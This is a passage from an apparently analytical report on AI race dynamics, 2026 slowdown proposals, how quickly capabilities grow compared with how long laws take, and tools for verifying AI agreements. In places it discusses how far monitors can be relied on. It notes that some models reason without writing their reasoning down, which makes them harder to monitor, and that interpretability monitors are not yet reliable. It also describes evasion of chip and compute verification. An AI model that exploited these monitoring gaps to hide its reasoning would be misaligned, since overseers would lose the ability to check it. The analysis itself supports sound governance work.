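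The outcome depends on how large that risk is. If it is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leading firm will at some point pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself, so much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder here, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This setting seems closer to that of real developers, who follow one another's releases and can change course.

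But a shared danger does not always produce restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because the shared loss cancels out of each player's calculation. A developer that thinks the disaster is equally likely whatever it does has no selfish reason to slow down. The leading developer in Fudenberg and Koh's model does have one, because pausing reduces the risk to its own profits.

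Armstrong and colleagues also set every team's payoff from a disaster to zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster harms all teams equally. Smaller accidents can be much worse for the company responsible and can delay its work, so carelessness doesn't always save time. For example, OpenAI had to pause its own model training after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

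Safety may even help a company compete. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is even partly right, precautions slow a company down less than is assumed in the model.

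*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development while the researchers varied the maximum risk. Their choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. But the risk was private, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat a danger to everybody.

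### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on an index that combines many benchmarks. Such scores are only a rough measure of Δ, because developers have stronger unreleased models and a company may have a research lead that no public test reveals. If the scores were a good measure, the leader would have almost no lead to give up for safety.

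Many people inside these companies describe their situation much as the race model does. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later it had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by refusing.

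The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. The Decoder noted that they disagreed among themselves. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but weaker evidence that they want to slow down now.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year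 or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

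Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic but also rents data centre capacity to it, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the direction.

An essay calling for a slowdown could come from a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down or from one that wants to freeze the race while it is ahead. The costs a company accepts are better evidence of its motives. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). These delays cost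 real money, but they are short, as one would expect from companies with close rivals.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. In Gan's model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much compute goes into research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

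Those figures are illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from judgments by the AI Futures Project and fits the model so that companies race at an assumed speed. The comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages. If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so much of the benefit disappears.

Judging by the 2026 statements, many leaders would probably accept a slowdown if their rivals did too, but they may not be free to arrange one. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei also expected some forms of coordination to need the government's help. That help was far from certain, since President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. By early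 December there were still no new laws.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council and has attacked calls for a slowdown, questioned in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) presented this challenge as exposing the companies. The question is fair to put to any single company, but a company that slows down alone has to worry more about losing ground to competitors than about getting permission. Companies that slow down together might need permission because of antitrust law.

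When Amodei outlined possible legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Sacks wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had similarly complained in September that Amodei's proposals would concentrate power in Anthropic. Even Karpf (2026), who wants regulation, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

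Lawmakers could answer part of Sacks's objection by applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models. That would leave out smaller models, which can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. But a limit on the speed of frontier development would fall mainly on the companies now asking for it, so it is hard to explain as a way of burdening start-ups.

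Even if the charge is true and the rules protect large companies from competition, they could still reduce the risk of disaster. In the race model, having fewer competitors usually increases safety, so some of what Sacks objects to would help. But it would also concentrate control of the strongest AI. A law that gave the decisions to public officials would at least keep the leading companies from judging their own rivals.

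### The fear of handing the lead to China

Amodei accepts much of the best-known argument against restraint. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, and its proposed slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead.

Competition is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind and could soon catch up. Bauschard (2026) concedes this point in *The Race to What?*, despite being sceptical of talk about a race. Competition is a much weaker argument against a delay shorter than the US lead, or against an agreement that includes China.

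Bauschard also asks what it means to lead in AI, and how slightly better models would give a country military dominance when that also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these factors, it is unclear why the United States should expect to control it. Winning the race with an unsafe system would not give a country the advantage it sought.

Bauschard asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The answer matters particularly in the race model, because the leader's safety is limited to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the follower's enmity. Export controls may increase Δ by slowing China down, but they also increase e if they convince Chinese leaders that an American victory would be intolerable. If both rose by half, the limit on American safety would stay the same. Controls combined with credible assurances about how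 the winner would behave should therefore work better than controls alone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the loser of a safe race is worse off than the winner by an amount W, which has much the same role as enmity. But governments may not reason this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

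In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky worries that someone who hears only that AI will be powerful may conclude that their own side should hurry. He argues that the question of who will build powerful AI first is easier to understand than the possibility that everyone will lose, and that national security officials are used to thinking about staying ahead.

The White House took steps in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which makes it harder to claim that cooperation between the two countries is impossible in principle. However, a hotline would not limit what either country builds, and any agreement that did would need verification.

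### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different source of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If a country saw a rival trying to build AI that would give the rival lasting dominance, it could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if these failed, with physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected this response might not try to build such AI. The paper compares this situation to nuclear deterrence and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction.

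Large data centres are visible and fragile, so the threat to sabotage them is somewhat credible. It also does not require the two sides to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh cite the proposal as one account of how the United States and China might sustain cooperation, which suggests that sabotage could enforce an agreement rather than replace one.

On its own, the threat looks unreliable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas an AI project can become dangerous through a series of software improvements that satellites cannot detect. A government would have to decide how much progress justified an attack, and its rival would have to guess where that line was. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, the evidence might arrive too late. Each side would also have reasons to hide its work and spread it over more sites, which would make monitoring harder.

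Mistakes could be disastrous. Dafoe warns that AI could make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage, and sabotage would be most tempting in such a crisis. Even if the threat of sabotage worked perfectly between governments, it would not stop two American companies from racing each other as long as they stayed below the level that would provoke an attack.

### Whether competition decides the outcome anyway

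A more pessimistic view is that none of these arrangements can last, because competition favours those who ignore them. Dafoe developed this idea in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. Over long periods, groups that refuse powerful technologies lose wealth, territory or influence to military and economic rivals that adopt them. People may choose freely at each step and still arrive at the outcome that competition favours.

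Dafoe's AI agenda warns that competition could erode values. Actors who put their values ahead of staying competitive have less power in the next round of competition, so over many rounds the surviving actors may care about little except competing.

This argument is serious over centuries but weaker over the next few years. Selection of this kind needs many rounds and many competitors, and its effects appear on average. Today there are a few frontier developers, most of them in two countries, and a handful of people could change the outcome by reaching an agreement. Moreover, in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same competitive pressure can lead to either racing or restraint.

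Competition also depends on the rules that govern it. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. A company that cannot sell an untested model gains little by finishing it early. This argument is harder to make about competition between countries, because no higher authority can impose such a rule on all of them. A government can loosen its regulations to help its companies catch up, and its rivals will then feel pressure to do the same.

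## How fast AI changes and how long institutions take

Writing a law takes about as long whether its subject changes slowly or quickly. The AI models on the market when a law takes effect may be very different from the ones lawmakers had in mind when they began writing it.

### How fast AI is changing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the time horizon measure. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and tested AI models on the same tasks. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

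AI is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest for new capabilities, by 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

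Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model performed about as well as the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Open-weight models are probably even further behind developers' unreleased models.

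### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, partly because ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal. Some of the delay was deliberate, to give companies time to prepare.

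A single state can be quicker. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced in January 2025, although the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. The table shows how much AI would change during delays of various lengths if METR's doubling time held and costs kept falling at Epoch AI's rate.

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
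| News of the Medicare breach reaching Australia's prime minister's office | 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 10-fold | 13-fold |
| A typical bill that takes a year and a half | 18 months | 32-fold | 47-fold |
| AI Act, from entry into force to enforcement | 24 months | 100-fold | 170-fold |

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times during a bill that takes 18 months, a 32-fold increase. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. In March 2025 Forethought was still citing about seven months, which would mean only a sixfold increase over the same period.

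Lawmakers can partly allow for fast changes in AI by writing laws that officials can update. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change, without new legislation, the amount of training compute above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. But officials cannot give themselves new powers this way.

### What the arithmetic does not show

A 32-fold longer time horizon does not make a model 32 times as capable or as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. So the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but the best models had passed this range by March 2025, so the easier tasks can't explain the rapid growth since then.

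The trend is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in the doubling time, in either direction, would put the 32-fold figure between 23-fold and 47-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

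A more serious doubt is whether the benchmark tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, real work would stay about 18 months behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the gap will keep widening. The comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which has published less of it.

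This may be partly because developers train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

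The cost figures also leave out the price of checking an AI's answers. A company may still have to pay somebody to do that, and that price doesn't fall 13-fold a year.

Regulators cannot use these averages to predict when a model will cross a particular threshold, such as being able to break into a hospital's network without help. That might happen in the first month of an 18-month legislative process or years after it ends. The averages give lawmakers more reason to expect their assumptions to be out of date by the end of the process than to expect any specific danger to have arrived.

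### The time available to prepare defences

When a frontier developer first builds a model with a dangerous ability, nobody else may have anything similar for several months. Meanwhile, the developer can give the model to the people who maintain widely used software, who can use it to find flaws and write fixes, which users then have to install. In a post on Kimi K3.1 Pro, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag of open-weight models as "advance notice" of when an ability will be available without a closed developer's protections.

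In July the institute estimated that the notice period in cybersecurity was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that it has broadly held since then. Outsiders get the full notice only if the developer tells them about the ability promptly, and the period could end early if someone stole the model's parameters.

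At the average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, the cost of using the ability falls about fourfold during the 6.5-month lag. At the faster rate that Roodman and Bye found for new capabilities, it would fall closer to tenfold. Criminals who could not have afforded to use the ability at first may therefore be able to do so by the time they can download it.

A fix also has to be installed before it protects users. In a controlled test, Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A published fix can therefore help attackers until users install it, and a hospital that updates its computers twice a year could easily let most of a six-month warning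 pass before it does so.

Events this autumn suggest that defenders are already struggling to keep up. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to repair the internet. However, he expected the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

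A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. Once the company publishes the model's parameters, none of these measures works on downloaded copies, and a law passed a month later can do little more than punish some uses.

Publishing a model can still be worthwhile. AISI lists benefits that include private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and some kinds of safety research. But a developer that waits can still publish later. The commercial pressure not to wait can be strong. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it had run short of computing capacity. It planned to publish the model's parameters within ten days of the unveiling, which would let other organisations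 run the model on their own machines.

### A century in a decade

So far the comparison has assumed that AI progresses at roughly its present rate. Forethought's Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI would eventually speed up technology in general, and that a century's worth of progress could fit into a decade. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. The amount of research that people do worldwide grows by about 4% a year.
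2. The amount that AI could do grows far faster. Developers get about 10 times as much work from the same chips each year and have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, so the number of AI "researchers" they could run grows about 25-fold a year.
3. This makes little difference to total research while AI does only a small part of it. Once AI does as much as people do, the total starts growing at close to AI's rate. They expect that point within two decades and perhaps well within one.
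4. Extra effort has diminishing returns, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, they calculate that a century of progress in ten years would need research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade.
5. Physical experiments and equipment would hold research back further, so they raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold.
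6. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not set off a self-reinforcing improvement in its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year after AI matches people, or about 10 million-fold in a decade.

Ten million is a thousand times what they need, so the conclusion would hold even if the growth rates were far off. An error about experiments is a greater risk, because the allowance for them in the fifth step is an assumption. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a million more analysts will not shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance enough to raise the average, and that so much spare intelligence would let researchers design much better experiments. This is plausible for some fields, but nobody has tested it on the scale they describe.

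The consequences for institutions come from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up tenfold, people would go through the same history in less time. But people cannot think, negotiate or learn ten times as fast, so for them the effect is like having less time awake. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

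At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Formal procedures would also limit how fast institutions could respond. In 2020 the US drug regulator met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology advanced ten times faster, a process as long as the AI Act's would span more than 50 years of change at the old rate.

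AI advisers might help officials read evidence and draft rules faster. They would be less help with a public consultation, an election or a negotiation between governments that distrust each other, unless people were willing to let AI make more of the decisions.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through the same slow processes as electricity and the internet did, and that people can remain in control of it. They count both of those as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

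Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through the economy. A better model can arrive overnight, but a company still has to build a reliable product around it. Its customers then have to retrain staff, change how they work and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because the gains came from redesigning the whole factory rather than replacing the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread in a similar way.

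They expect organisations to be most cautious where mistakes are most dangerous. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked good in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Organisations can often discover such failures only by using a system in the real world, where they have to go slowly for safety. High benchmark scores do not remove this limit on speed, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes the work hard.

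They also doubt that a sudden leap to superintelligence would overturn all this. Some tasks, such as forecasting political events, may have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Power also depends on access to money, machines and institutions, which people can withhold. If they are right, governments will have time to learn from experience, and a policy that restricts AI to a few trusted companies could do harm by concentrating power. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening defences against all hacking, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

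Evidence since then supports parts of their case. A study found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code (Ars Technica, cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026). Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work to see whether they could replace its staff, and concluded "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's more open-ended tasks.

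Other evidence suggests that adoption is faster than it was for electricity. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Bogaart and colleagues found that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. However, frequent use by individuals is very different from reorganising an institution, such as a hospital, around AI.

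Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals, courts and schools will change slowly, which gives governments more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs and public services. Their argument is less reassuring about uses that do not need wide adoption, because a criminal with a downloaded model does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Slow adoption may even increase this risk, since a hospital that is slow to use AI is probably also slow to install security fixes.

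AI research is another exception, since a developer can use a new model in its own work on the day it finishes training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November report on Anthropic in which METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

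### Forecasts for 2027

That report was the main reason the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

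Their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027 for the AI researcher. Extending recent trends in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027. Trends in how much of its research Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and trends in how much faster staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on recent data from one company, and Anthropic had METR remove some of the most important evidence from its public report. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now think AI has already caused.

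Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasting record is mixed but respectable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Progress was therefore slower than they had expected, but probably much faster than most people who dismissed the scenario had expected.

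If a legislature introduces a bill in January 2027 and takes 18 months to bring it into force, the law will take effect in July 2028, later than nearly all of these dates. If the group is right, governments will have to rely mostly on their current laws when the first superhuman AI researchers arrive, plus any emergency powers they can agree on beforehand. If the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast of 2050 for AGI is closer to the truth, legislators will have time to pass about 15 such bills in succession, and could use each one to correct mistakes in the one before.

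## Tools for checking AI systems and verifying agreements

An emergency agreement to slow down would help only if each side could tell whether the others were keeping it. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Even if both countries keep a promise that nobody can check, each has reason to suspect the other. Harack, Trager and colleagues expect such a promise to have little effect on what states do (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

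Checks can deter cheating even if they sometimes miss it. A government should expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain. If the penalty is five times the gain, any chance of detection above 20% should be enough. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may think the gain outweighs any realistic penalty, and then even a small chance of escaping detection could tempt it.

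### Testing what a model can do

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and measure how well it does them. In a safety evaluation, they look at how the model behaves, for example whether it helps someone who asks for a weapon design. Testers must at least be able to send the model questions and read its answers. Both kinds of evaluation produce scores, and someone still has to judge whether those scores indicate danger.

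Developers and government institutes routinely use evaluations, and the EU's AI Act requires them for the most advanced models. Legislators passed this requirement before the science could fully support it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* that many kinds of risk had no evaluation, and that it was unclear how far to trust the evaluations that did exist. Testers have learned a lot since, but a model's success on a dangerous task is still much stronger evidence that it has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one.

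Under an international agreement, a foreign government would also have to be sure that the model it tested was the one in use. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips, could help. The chip runs only code that both parties have approved, and releases only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which code ran on private data from several organisations without revealing it. The testers also need privacy, since a test about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

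### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model as it runs and try to use them to describe what it is "thinking". They need access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can study a closed model this way only if the developer lets them.

Interpretability researchers originally aimed to explain fully how a model works. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from this goal by December 2025 (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that developers may no longer be able to rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing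 its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining it completely, and Anthropic already runs monitors that use this method. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Interpretability is therefore more useful to a regulator after an incident, for finding out why a model acted as it did, than as a condition for a licence. It would probably not yet settle the dispute between the two colleagues in Karnofsky's story.

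### Tracking chips and building checks into them

Most verification proposals start with compute, because frontier developers need thousands of chips and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a model.

Export and sales records show who bought a chip and where the seller sent it, but not where it is now. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

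A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the location to a region, but not to a building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method works only if each chip's cryptographic key stays secret, and it does not show what the chip is doing.

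The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported chips. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that it could implement them, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators may include the bill in this year's defence act. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also lets the department choose between location signals, inspections and other methods. The inspections need only be "periodic", which may give a smuggler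 time to prepare.

More ambitious designs would make the chip count its calculations and report a signed total, or stop working without a valid licence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters of this kind, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist a dishonest owner. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, using less than 1% of its transistors.

One obstacle is the time needed to deploy the meters. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, plus four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, if chip companies started in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Another obstacle is that China would have to trust a meter inside a chip that an American company designed. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without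 destroying it.

### Monitoring data centres

Inspectors can count chips and install cameras with existing technology, as long as the host lets them in. Ansari rates inspection as ready to use, but it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous coverage.

Power meters provide continuous coverage. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night. The reading roughly indicates how much computing the site does but not what it is for, since a climate simulation can produce a reading much like that of AI training. Software that also uses network and chip data has recognised training with 95% accuracy, but on systems whose operators were not trying to mislead it. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

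Analysts can search for data centres by satellite without anyone's permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test sample but missed all four below that size.

### Checking what a training run did

None of these methods shows whether a known data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that could, using devices added to existing hardware:

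1. A device on the network cables computes a hash of the data entering and leaving a group of chips. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them.
2. The operator and the foreign verifier both store the hashes. Only the operator keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
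4. Each side's own computers there repeat the calculation and check whether it gives the recorded result and complies with the rules.
5. If the two sides' computers agree, only the verdict leaves the building.

Random sampling lets a verifier detect a forbidden job by checking only a small share of the records. If the job produced 500 records and the verifier checked one record in a hundred, the chance of picking at least one of them would be over 99%. This assumes that the device recorded the job and that checking one of its records would reveal the violation.

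Cankaya's working draft sets targets for the system. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two early tests. Amodo, an engineering firm with a commercial interest in the idea, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which is far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips. At Lucid Computing, a start-up, a government-funded team attacks a set of H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures.

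Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and install such external devices within several months of focused work. They expect the whole system to take longer, judging in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining chip features and two kinds of external device with whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. The last three methods are available now, but how well they work depends on the loyalty of the people involved in a violation.

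### Two rivals and a training limit

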